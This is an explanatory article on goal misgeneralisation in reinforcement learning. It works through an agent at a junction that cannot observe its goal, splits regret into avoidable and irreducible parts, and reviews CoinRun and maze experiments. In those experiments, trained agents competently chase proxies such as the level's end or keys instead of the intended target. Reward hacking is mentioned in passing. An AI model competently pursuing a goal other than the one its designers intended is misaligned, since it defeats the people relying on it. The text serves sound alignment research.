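# Goal misgeneralisation when the agent cannot observe its intended goal

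## Background: goals, observations and what it means for a goal to be hidden

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its designers intended. Most research on it concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high numerical score. In the best-known cases, the system could observe the intended goal but pursued something else that had usually coincided with it. A goal can also vary from one occasion to the next without affecting the system's inputs. The system may then act just as skilfully and just as wrongly, in this case because it cannot tell which goal applies.

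### Reward, policy and episode

A reinforcement learning *agent* acts in an *environment*, which may be a video game, a simulated building or a website with its visitors. At each step the agent receives an *observation* and chooses an action. Its *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, nowadays usually a neural network. The designers write a *reward function*, which gives a number for what happens at each step. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. In the notation of *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an episode $\tau$ of $T$ steps has return $G(\tau)$, and a policy $\pi$ has expected return $J(\pi)$:

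$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t,\qquad J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[G(\tau)].$$

During *training*, the agent plays through many episodes while an algorithm adjusts the network to raise $J$. *Deployment* is the use of the trained policy. The network usually no longer changes during deployment, but the agent may face situations that differ from those in training.

In a small example, an agent walks down a corridor to a junction, past obstacles that change from episode to episode. Food lies at the end of either the left or the right arm, and the environment picks the side at the start of each episode. The agent cannot see the food from the junction and cannot turn back once it has entered an arm. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for reaching the empty end. In training, the food is more often on the left. The side with the food is a *hidden goal* because it varies between episodes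 and the agent's current observation does not show it.

It is natural to picture the agent receiving its reward as a dog receives a biscuit. Sam Ringer's essay *Models Don't “Get Reward”* rejects that picture for ordinary reinforcement learning. There, the model first acts through a batch of episodes. The reward function then scores what it did. Finally, gradient descent, a procedure of many small numerical adjustments, changes the network's parameters so that well-scored actions become more likely. The simplest such algorithm, known as REINFORCE, makes the point visible in one line:

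$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,G(\tau)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\eta$ for the step size, $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action. The return $G(\tau)$ multiplies the adjustment but is not an input to the policy, which receives only $o_t$. At the junction, the training program uses the food's location to strengthen the turns that led to it, but the network never receives the side the food was on as an input. Designers can therefore train a policy on a goal it never observes.

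A reader's comment under Ringer's essay notes that designers can include the reward in the agent's inputs or leave it out, and that they usually leave it out. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study an agent whose observations include its past reward. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changes with every episode. Once it visits a wrong sphere, it has evidence about the right order. A *goal signal* is anything in an agent's inputs that carries information about which goal applies, and past reward can be one.

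### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Most later work cites the definition that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. An agent misgeneralises its goal if, in a changed environment, it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward $R'$, and so earns little of the training reward $R$. Their running example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. They call $R$ the intended objective and $R'$ the behavioural objective, or more plainly, the *intended goal* and the *proxy goal*. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the failure as competent behaviour towards the wrong objective on unfamiliar inputs.

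"Appears to optimise" needs a test, and Langosco and colleagues take one from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what happened in an episode. Under the *agent* explanation, the policy is pursuing some reward function $R$. Under the *device* explanation, it is a fixed rule $d$ with no goal behind it. Each explanation is an average over many candidates, weighted by how plausible each candidate was beforehand ($\eta$):

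$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

A common choice for the agent distribution is $p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\propto\exp(R(\tau))$, so a trajectory's probability increases exponentially with its reward. A policy then undergoes goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)>p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ holds on average over the trajectories it produces there. We can also use Bayes' rule with the same quantities to calculate the probability that the policy is pursuing each possible goal.

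Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. One policy reliably went to the square where the goal had been in training. The negative log-probability of its trajectories was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means a better fit), so the method classed it as an agent with probability 0.9999. Another policy had memorised a single route and behaved randomly elsewhere. It scored 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, and its probability of being an agent was about 0.07. The method also classed a third policy, which found the goal wherever it was, as an agent. The method can therefore detect whether a policy pursues a goal, but the definition's second condition, low reward, is needed to tell whether that goal is the wrong one.

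That second condition is loosely defined. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never say what counts as low reward. They concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and that the calculations soon become intractable outside toy environments. In practice, researchers mostly judge informally, looking for a simple goal that fits the behaviour.

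Shah and colleagues' definition does not use the two mixtures and applies to any learning system. A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as brief further training, would make it do the task well there. Its behaviour is *consistent with* a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with another goal and not with the intended one. Unlike Langosco and colleagues' definition, this one requires the model to be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. It does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

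Both definitions exclude plain loss of skill. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They also gave it a companion that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent skilfully followed the companion around every obstacle while accumulating penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation. The agent also lost more reward in that case than when it was merely stuck.

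Goal misgeneralisation differs from specification gaming, or reward hacking, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the agent can score highly on the reward function while doing what nobody wanted. An agent that misgeneralises scores poorly on the reward it was trained with. Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) stress in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that this can happen even when the specification is correct. At the junction, the reward function is already right in every episode, so correcting it cannot fix the problem.

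### Distinguishing situations

Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. Neither condition guarantees that the agent will follow the proxy.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn "comes apart" into a definition. They call each concrete situation a level, $\theta$, and write $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in that level under the intended goal $R$, with $\tilde R$ for the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal:

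$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

If every policy that is best for the proxy in a level is also best for the intended goal, training in that level gives no signal against pursuing the proxy perfectly. A policy's *regret* in a level is the gap between its return on the intended goal and the best achievable return. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy has regret greater than a chosen margin $C$. In the main example, a mouse must reach a piece of cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze, and a maze with the cheese elsewhere is a distinguishing level for the proxy "go to the corner". The dangerous shift is from a training distribution in which a very small share $\alpha$ of levels are distinguishing to a deployment distribution in which a large share $\beta$ are.

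If the proxy at the junction is "go to the end of the left arm", every episode with the food on the right is a distinguishing situation. The mouse, however, can see the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume in their main results that the policy observes the level. They discuss the case where it doesn't in an appendix. In that case, some regret may be irreducible because no policy can determine which level it is in.

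### Tasks with a hidden part

Two standard formalisms describe tasks in which the agent lacks part of the picture. In a *partially observed Markov decision process* (POMDP), which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to Åström in 1965, the environment has an underlying state that the agent cannot use directly. It has to act on what it has seen and done so far:

$$a_t\sim\pi(a_t\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

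Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a narrower model for hidden facts that stay fixed. Each episode has a context $c$, and the context selects which decision process the agent is in:

$$\mathcal{M}(c)=(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{A},\,p^{c},\,r^{c},\,\pi_0^{c}).$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$ are the same in every context, while the transition probabilities $p^c$, the reward $r^c$ and the starting distribution $\pi_0^c$ may depend on the context. The motivating example is a website whose visitors differ in age, gender and location. If the site has this information, it can learn a separate model for each group. Otherwise, it has to infer these attributes from the pages a visitor opens. Any such task is also a POMDP whose state includes the unchanging context, but the separate notation distinguishes the context from the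 rest of the state, which can change.

Later authors usually add a probability distribution over contexts. In *NASimJax* (2026), a simulator for training penetration-testing agents, the environment draws $c$ at the start of each episode and the agent maximises its return averaged over contexts. The agent may not know which context it is in. *When to ASK* (2026), a paper on agents that consult a language model when unsure, explains that this is because two different states in two different contexts can produce the same observation.

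A hidden goal is the special case in which the context changes the reward. Hallak and colleagues set this case aside in their analysis and let only the transitions vary. Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues (2021) study it in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs*. In their setting, the environment draws one of several reward functions at the start of each episode, and the agent does not observe which. They report that efficient learning required several new ideas even with only two reward functions.

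We can describe the goal at the junction as varying between the left end and the right end, or as always being "reach the food", with only the food's location varying. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. A reward of 1 for reaching the food, with the food in an unseen place, gives each walk the same return as a reward function that rewards the left end in some episodes and the right end in others. Under either description, the agent's behaviour depends on whether anything in its inputs varies with the side the food is on.

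### Where the goal signal is, and which policies can use it

The corridor can be set up in three ways. If a window in the wall lets the agent see the food from the junction, the goal is in the current observation. If a lamp at the start of the corridor shines red for left and green for right, and is out of sight by the time the agent must turn, the goal is hidden but recoverable from the agent's history. If there is no window or lamp, the agent cannot tell where the food is from either its current observation or its history.

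*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) builds tasks like the lamp example. An agent sees a string of symbols and has to steer a hidden automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each symbol, into an accepting state. In one task, the hidden state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. No single symbol shows this, but the full sequence determines it, so an agent that keeps count always knows the state.

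An agent's history often solves the problem only in part. If the food stays on the same side of the junction throughout an episode and the agent can visit several times, it can learn the side on its first visit, but it has to make that visit without knowing. Hallak and colleagues observe that some loss is certain in each new episode until the agent has identified the context. They suggest aiming for the best worst-case result over all contexts if episodes are too short for the agent to do so.

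How a policy can use a goal signal also depends on its design. A *memoryless policy* chooses each action from the current observation alone, $\pi(a_t\mid o_t)$. The networks that Langosco and colleagues trained were feedforward, so they had no memory. A *recurrent policy* updates an internal state $h_t$ at every step and uses it to choose actions, so information from earlier in the episode can affect later choices. A third design adds a *context input*, $\pi(a_t\mid o_t,c)$, through which the designers specify the goal with a label, a picture of the target or an instruction.

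| Can the policy know the side at the junction? | Memoryless | Recurrent | Memoryless with a context input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food visible from the junction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lamp at the start of the corridor only | No | Yes, if it has learned to retain the colour | Yes |
| No window and no lamp | No | No | Yes |

A policy may have information about which goal applies and not use it. For example, it may receive the side as an input and still turn left every time. A *goal-blind policy* cannot use this information because its past and present inputs don't contain any.

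Whether a goal-blind policy can misgeneralise its goal depends on the definition. For Langosco and colleagues, it is enough that the agent looks purposeful and scores badly, as it does when it gets past new obstacles to the left arm in a deployment where the food is usually on the right. Under Shah and colleagues' capability clause, the answer depends on the deployment. If the food is now always on the right, a little retraining would send the agent there, so the agent counts as capable and its failure as goal misgeneralisation. If the food is on either side equally often, no retraining will let the agent find it reliably unless its inputs change, so on a strict reading the failure is one of capability. This is an odd result, because the agent walks faultlessly and lacks only a piece of information.

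## What an agent does when nothing tells it the goal

### Reward averaged over goals

A goal-blind policy behaves the same way whichever goal applies, because nothing in its inputs differs from one goal to another. Training nevertheless scores it under all of them. If $p(g)$ is the share of training episodes with goal $g$, and $J_g(\pi)$ is the policy's expected return in those episodes, training works to raise the weighted average

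$$J(\pi)=\sum_g p(g)\,J_g(\pi).$$

A policy that observes the goal can maximise each term of this sum separately by behaving differently under each goal, but a goal-blind policy must behave the same way under all of them. For the goal-blind policy, a gain under a common goal can therefore outweigh a total loss under a rare one.

The average takes a simpler form if the goals differ only in what they reward. A goal-blind policy then produces the same trajectories with the same probabilities under every goal. Averaging its returns gives the same number as scoring it with a single averaged reward function:

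$$\bar R(s,a,s')=\sum_g p(g)\,R_g(s,a,s').$$

Training on a mixture of hidden goals is therefore equivalent to training on one fixed goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose the food in the junction task is on the left in 90% of training episodes, there is no window or lamp, and the agent makes one visit per episode. The averaged reward is then 0.9 for reaching the left end and 0.1 for reaching the right end.

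Let $q$ be the probability that the agent turns left. Its expected return in training is

$$J(q)=0.9\,q+0.1\,(1-q)=0.1+0.8\,q.$$

The expected reward rises steadily with $q$, so the best policy is to turn left every time, which earns 0.9 on average. Turning left in 90% of episodes, to match the food, earns only 0.82. An episode in which the agent turns right and finds food does make right turns more likely. But if the network computes $q$ from one adjustable number through the logistic function, the average gradient is $0.8\,q(1-q)$, which is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1, so training on average pushes the agent left from wherever it starts. If the food were on either side equally often, the average gradient would be zero, and chance would decide which way the agent learned to turn.

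If deployment reverses the frequencies, so that the food is on the right in 90% of episodes, the return of "always left" falls to 0.1. The agent still gets past every obstacle and reaches the left end promptly, but the food is usually not there.

Better optimisation would not have prevented this. For agents that observe which level they are in, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that pursues only the proxy can pass training if the share $\alpha$ of distinguishing levels is at most the tolerance $\varepsilon$, the amount by which training may fall short of the best possible return. If the agent could see the food, "always left" would score 0.1 less than the best policy, so training with a tolerance below 0.1 would rule it out. Because the agent cannot see the food, "always left" is exactly optimal, and even a perfect optimiser would produce it.

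### A lamp that is usually right

Now we add a lamp that the agent can see from the junction. It shows red for left and green for right. In training, the lamp correctly indicates the food's side in 95% of episodes, whether the food is on the left or the right. Following the lamp therefore earns 0.95 on average, slightly more than always turning left.

It may seem odd to trust a green light when the food is so rarely on the right. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is there:

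$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{green})=\frac{0.1\times0.95}{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.05}\approx0.68.$$

So turning right on green is modestly better. If the lamp matched the food in fewer than 90% of episodes, following it would do worse than "always left", which earns 0.9 without it. Training would then produce an agent that ignored the lamp, even though the lamp was partly informative.

Suppose that in deployment the lamp lights up red or green at random with equal probability. Following it now earns 0.5 on average, wherever the food tends to be. The policy's network and the kind of input it receives are unchanged, but it has become goal-blind because the colour no longer carries information about the food. If the food is still on the left in 90% of episodes, the cruder policy "always left" would still earn 0.9.

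An agent cannot tell from a single episode that the lamp has failed, because both colours also occurred in training. Over many episodes the share of red would fall from 86% to 50%, but an agent that keeps no memory between episodes cannot detect this.

### Splitting the regret

In these examples, a policy with the same inputs could avoid some of the agent's loss but not all of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues separate the avoidable and unavoidable parts in an appendix on partially observable environments. They consider only policies in a set $\Phi$. To model an agent that cannot tell some situations apart, they include in $\Phi$ only policies that act identically in those situations.

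As before, $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the policy's expected return in level $\theta$ on the intended goal. A distribution over levels is $\Lambda$, and $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average return over it. The regret in a single level compares the policy with the best member of $\Phi$ for that level:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'\in\Phi}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

This comparison gives the rival policy an advantage. At the junction, "always right" is the best available policy when the food is on the right, and "always left" is the best when it is on the left. The agent has enough information to follow either policy, but not enough to choose the better one for each episode.

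Averaging over levels gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\Lambda)=M-V(\pi;\Lambda),\qquad M=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\max_{\pi'\in\Phi}V(\pi';\theta)\Big].$$

The number $M$ does not depend on $\pi$. The policy with the smallest average regret is therefore the one with the highest average return, and its regret is $M-\max_{\pi'\in\Phi}V(\pi';\Lambda)$. Adding and subtracting that highest return splits the regret in two:

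$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi;\Lambda)=\underbrace{\max_{\pi'\in\Phi}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda)}_{\text{shortfall}}+\underbrace{\min_{\pi'\in\Phi}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi';\Lambda)}_{\text{irreducible regret}}.$$

The shortfall is the gap in return between the policy and the best single policy with the same information. The irreducible regret is the regret that even this best policy has, because it does not observe which level it is in. When a policy observes the level, the irreducible regret is zero, so the regret equals the shortfall.

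For "always left" in the reversed deployment, $M$ is 1 and the return is 0.1, so the regret is 0.9. The best policy without a goal signal is now "always right", which earns 0.9. The shortfall is therefore 0.8 and the irreducible regret 0.1. The same calculation covers the other cases:

| Policy | Food on the left | Lamp | Return | Shortfall | Irreducible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 90% | None | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
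| Always left | 10% | None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Always left | 50% | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Follow the lamp | 90% | Right in 95% of episodes | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Follow the lamp | 90% | Random | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Follow the lamp | 50% | Random | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent could not have avoided the shortfall of 0.8 on a single visit. Another policy with the same inputs would have earned 0.9, but the formula selects that policy using the deployment frequencies, which the agent did not have. In training, the food was usually on the left, and nothing the agent observed before the turn indicated that this had changed. The designers could remove the shortfall by retraining the agent on the new frequencies.

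The table also shows why a low return is poor evidence about the cause of a failure. An agent that follows a random lamp earns 0.5 in both of the last two rows. In one row it loses 0.4 by following the lamp, while in the other no policy with the same inputs could have earned more.

### Limited training data has a similar effect

In the junction task, the agent cannot see the food. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent can be in much the same position even when everything is visible, because it cannot be sure from a limited set of training situations how the rest of the environment works.

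The first example is a robot zookeeper that must find the otters. It can peek through the habitat windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure. Training favours the map, because the robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo it may misread the drawing, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would have done better to peek. The map does show where the otters are, but the robot's experience is too limited for it to be sure of reading the map correctly.

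The formal version uses the training evidence $\mathcal D$ and a probability distribution $P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)$ over the environments $\mathcal M$ that remain possible given that evidence. Ghosh and colleagues imagine that every test episode begins with a draw from this distribution, and that the agent then acts without knowing which environment it is in. They call the result an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observed task whose hidden part is the agent's own uncertainty. If the prior over environments is correct, a policy's expected return at test time is its average over the possible environments:

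$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal M\sim P(\mathcal M\mid\mathcal D)}\big[J_{\mathcal M}(\pi)\big].$$

This is the same average over hidden goals, with possible environments in place of goals and degrees of belief in place of frequencies. It also applies to CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues point out that their training levels leave the reward function underspecified, since a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level fit equally well. The agent can see the coin, but it cannot tell from the training levels which reward is the real one.

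*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) distinguishes *inherent* task uncertainty, where the environment really is a distribution over tasks, from purely *epistemic* uncertainty, where there is one true environment and the agent has not seen enough of it. The junction's uncertainty is inherent, so more training episodes would not make the food easier to locate. More maps would help the zookeeper, and levels with the coin elsewhere would show the CoinRun agent whether the goal is the coin or the end of the level.

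### How a policy should hedge

Ordinary training optimises the agent's policy for the training situations without accounting for this uncertainty. When the agent sees the full state, the best policy in those situations can be a fixed choice for each observation. Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of this with a game in which the agent guesses the label of a picture of clothing. After a wrong guess, the agent loses one point and sees the same picture again, for at most 20 guesses. They trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 10,000 images. When the trained agent got a new image wrong, it repeated the same guess until the episode ended. Two variants scored better on new images. One guessed at random after a first failure, and the other worked down its list of labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training images, so training gave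 no advantage to the variants that did better on new ones.

The best strategy for new images is the process of elimination, which needs a memory of earlier guesses. A memoryless policy does best by randomising, with probabilities proportional to the square root of how likely each label is:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\sqrt{p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)}.$$

If an image has two possible labels, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, an agent that always guesses the likelier one makes 2 wrong guesses on average, because one time in ten all 20 of its guesses are wrong. An agent using the square-root rule guesses the likelier label 75% of the time and averages about 0.6 wrong guesses. Elimination, which never repeats a wrong guess, averages 0.1. Guessing each label in proportion to its probability averages about 0.9, only slightly better than tossing a coin, which averages 1.

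Randomising helps when the agent gets another try, but not at the one-visit junction. When only the first guess counts, Ghosh and colleagues' derivation shows that the best policy is to always guess the most likely label, just as the earlier calculation gave "always left". How much an agent can learn from several visits depends on its memory.

A policy can also hedge by taking a safe action. Ghosh and colleagues construct a case with two equally likely environments and three actions. One action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another earns the reverse, and "stay" earns 0 in both. Staying is not the best action in either environment, but it is the best memoryless policy for an agent that does not know which one it is in, and no blend of the two environments' optimal policies would produce it. They also show that an action that is probably right can still be a bad choice.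 If an action earns 1 with probability 90% and loses more than 9 otherwise, always taking it is worse than choosing at random between it and doing nothing.

The junction can illustrate this too. Suppose the designers think there is a probability $s$ that deployment will reverse the frequencies. The expected return of "always left" is $0.9-0.8s$, which beats "always right" as long as $s$ is below 0.5. If there is also a side door that always pays 0.6, the door becomes better than "always left" once $s$ exceeds 0.375. An agent trained only on the original frequencies would still go left every time, because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

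Many training algorithms already reward a policy for some randomness, but Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can fail badly as a way to produce hedging. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent should be in each situation, and a general-purpose bonus is not adjusted for that.

Their algorithm, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combined policy. They tested it on four games from Procgen, the suite that includes CoinRun, with 200 training levels each. On new levels it clearly outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 levels of Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP's did not. An ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP. These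 results are good evidence that hedging improves scores on unfamiliar levels, but weaker evidence about goals, because the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels and nobody deliberately added a proxy goal.

The guarantee behind the epistemic POMDP also depends on the prior. A designer whose prior assigns zero probability to the food's frequencies reversing will wrongly conclude that "always left" is the right policy for deployment.

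### Missing information or misgeneralisation?

One could object that the junction agent's failure is not goal misgeneralisation. The agent turned left because left was the better bet, and it had no way to find out that the odds had changed. A person in its place would have done the same. On this view, the agent failed because it lacked information, and its goal played no part.

Several published formulations support the objection. Shah and colleagues begin with an intended function from inputs to outputs, which for a reinforcement learning agent means from observation histories to actions. Misgeneralisation can occur when two settings of a network's parameters both do well in training but behave differently in the test. CoinRun fits this description, since going to the coin and going to the end of the level both earn full reward in training. The junction without a lamp does not fit it, because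 no function of the agent's observations reliably leads to the food. The policy that does well in the reversed deployment earns only 0.1 in training, so there were never two policies that both did well in training.

An example in their appendix supports the same conclusion. A flight-booking assistant ranks flights by cost, number of stops and whether they involve night travel. Shah and colleagues consider it capable of choosing the most expensive flight, because changing its weights would be enough, but incapable of choosing the option with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no such feature. A policy with no input for the food's location seems similarly incapable of the task "go to the food".

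In one of their main examples, a grid game, an agent trained in short episodes full of monsters kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it should have switched to apples. They note that training contained enough information to tell the two goals apart, because the agent sometimes earned reward for apples and never for shields. Similarly, the sphere-visiting agent that followed a misleading companion could observe its own penalties.

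Other definitions mention inputs. Brown and Young define goal misgeneralisation as competent pursuit of unintended goals on out-of-distribution inputs, and Langosco and colleagues describe a changed environment as one in which the distribution of observations also changes. At the junction, the corridor looks the same as it did in training. The first observation whose frequency changes is the sight of an empty arm, which comes after the agent has chosen.

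The case for including the junction rests on the behavioural conditions in the definitions. The agent looks goal-directed and earns little reward after the reversal, as Langosco and colleagues' definition requires. It also meets their precondition about proxies, since "go to the left end" agrees with the intended goal in 90% of training episodes and 10% of deployment episodes. Shah and colleagues' capability clause allows a little retraining, which would bring the agent's return to 0.9, but they set no threshold, so it is unclear whether that counts as doing the task well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their main theorem about goal misgeneralisation to policies that observe only part of the level, which would be pointless if such policies could not misgeneralise.

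Supporters of including the junction case can add that the standard examples lack information too. No training level showed the CoinRun agent whether the coin or the end of the level earned the reward. If missing information were enough to disqualify a case, CoinRun would also be in doubt. Opponents have a good reply. Despite the gap in CoinRun's training data, the intended policy was still among those that did best in training, so a different network or algorithm might have found it, but the gap in the junction agent's observations ruled out the intended policy from the start.

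Some of the disagreement is about the prefix "mis". *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects that the term suggests an agent extending a concept wrongly, when the agent may never have had the concept. It gives the example of primates that invented condoms, who were not misapplying an idea of genetic fitness. One commenter replies that "generalisation" only means that an agent gets its updates in some situations and acts in others, and that "mis" expresses the programmer's standard of correctness. The junction agent generalised wrongly by that standard, though it made no error given the evidence it had. Another commenter objects that the word implies some natural correct way to generalise, and there is none for the agent to find at the junction.

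A more recent formalism, from *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), treats the failure as one of capability. It models an agent as a map from changes in the environment's distribution to policies, and calls the agent *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal after every such change. For example, an AI weather reporter that learns a station's wind gauge has jammed answers questions about wind from its prior expectations or the other instruments. Optimality is judged relative to what the agent observes, so the irreducible 0.1 would not count against the junction agent. The 0.8 would, because after the reversal a robustly capable agent would turn right. But this definition makes the change itself an input to the agent. A fixed network that receives the same observations before and after the reversal must keep turning the same way, so no such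 network is robustly capable at the junction.

On balance, the name is defensible for the 0.8, because the agent competently pursues the wrong end of the corridor and another policy with the same inputs would have served the designers much better. The name does not fit the 0.1, or the loss of 0.5 when the food is on either side equally often, because no policy with those inputs could avoid it. But the objection is right that the causes differ, and the cause determines the remedy. In CoinRun, a different inductive bias (a built-in preference among solutions that fit the training data) could in principle have led the agent to the coin. At the junction, no change of network or algorithm improves on "always left" in training. Balancing the training frequencies would remove the preference for the left, but every policy would then earn 0.5 in training. To find the food on both sides, the agent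 needs an input that depends on where the food is.

It can be hard to tell from behaviour which cause is at work. Shah and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it with the coin elsewhere, sometimes visible and sometimes not. It earned nearly identical rewards either way, presumably by running into the coin on its way to the end. Langosco and colleagues' agents were slightly more sensitive to the coin, missing it somewhat less often than an agent that treated it as invisible would have, but they still behaved almost as if they could not see it.

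## When the goal is in view and the agent still follows a proxy

The coin in CoinRun is part of the agent's input whenever it is on the screen, unlike the food at the junction. Langosco and colleagues' experiments, the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, used four games in which the agent can see its target. In each, the trained agent competently pursued something else.

### The four games

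All four games are adapted from the Procgen suite, which generates levels automatically so that agents cannot succeed by memorising them. The agents learned from screen images using PPO, typically for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Their feedforward networks received one frame at a time. This was enough in the mazes because each frame shows the whole maze.

In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin lay in a random accessible place, and the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

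Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. If there are 100,000 training levels, 2% gives the agent about 2,000 levels in which running to the end can mean missing the coin and losing the whole reward.

In the first maze experiment, the goal was a piece of cheese instead of a coin, and during training it was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere in the test mazes, the agent still went to the corner. Slightly varying the goal's position in training helped less than it did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region at the corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A likely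 reason is that an agent that heads for the corner when the cheese is two squares from the corner loses only a few steps, so training barely penalises following the proxy.

In the second maze experiment, the target in training was a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random, so location could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, so the agent had to choose between shape and colour. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This is goal misgeneralisation only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, since the training reward was equally consistent with a goal of seeking yellow things.

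Keys and Chests is a maze in which each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they got stuck trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen. Keys are useful only for opening chests, but the agents had encountered them earlier and more often than the reward, which may be why they learned to pursue them. The evidence is thinner than for the yellow gem because it consists of a description of the behaviour and a drop in return, without a count of how often the behaviour happened.

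Langosco and colleagues scripted the trajectories in their gridworld check of the formal definition, and they designed the misgeneralising ones to resemble what the maze agents had done. The check therefore adds no evidence about trained networks.

### Two proxies in one agent

PPO trains an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. PPO uses these predictions to measure whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. In CoinRun, the actor and the critic shared their image-processing layers but learned different proxies.

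To examine the critic, Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. To examine the actor, they made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest just to the left of the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. But in all 114 cases where the actor reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

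The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. In training these led to the same behaviour, since no agent could get past the wall. Correcting the critic may not be enough, because even if its predictions were right everywhere, the actor could still have learned a habit that agreed with them only on the training levels.

### Why training leaves a visible goal unused

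Looking for the coin and running right earn the same reward in training, so the resulting policy depends on which image features the network learns to use most quickly.

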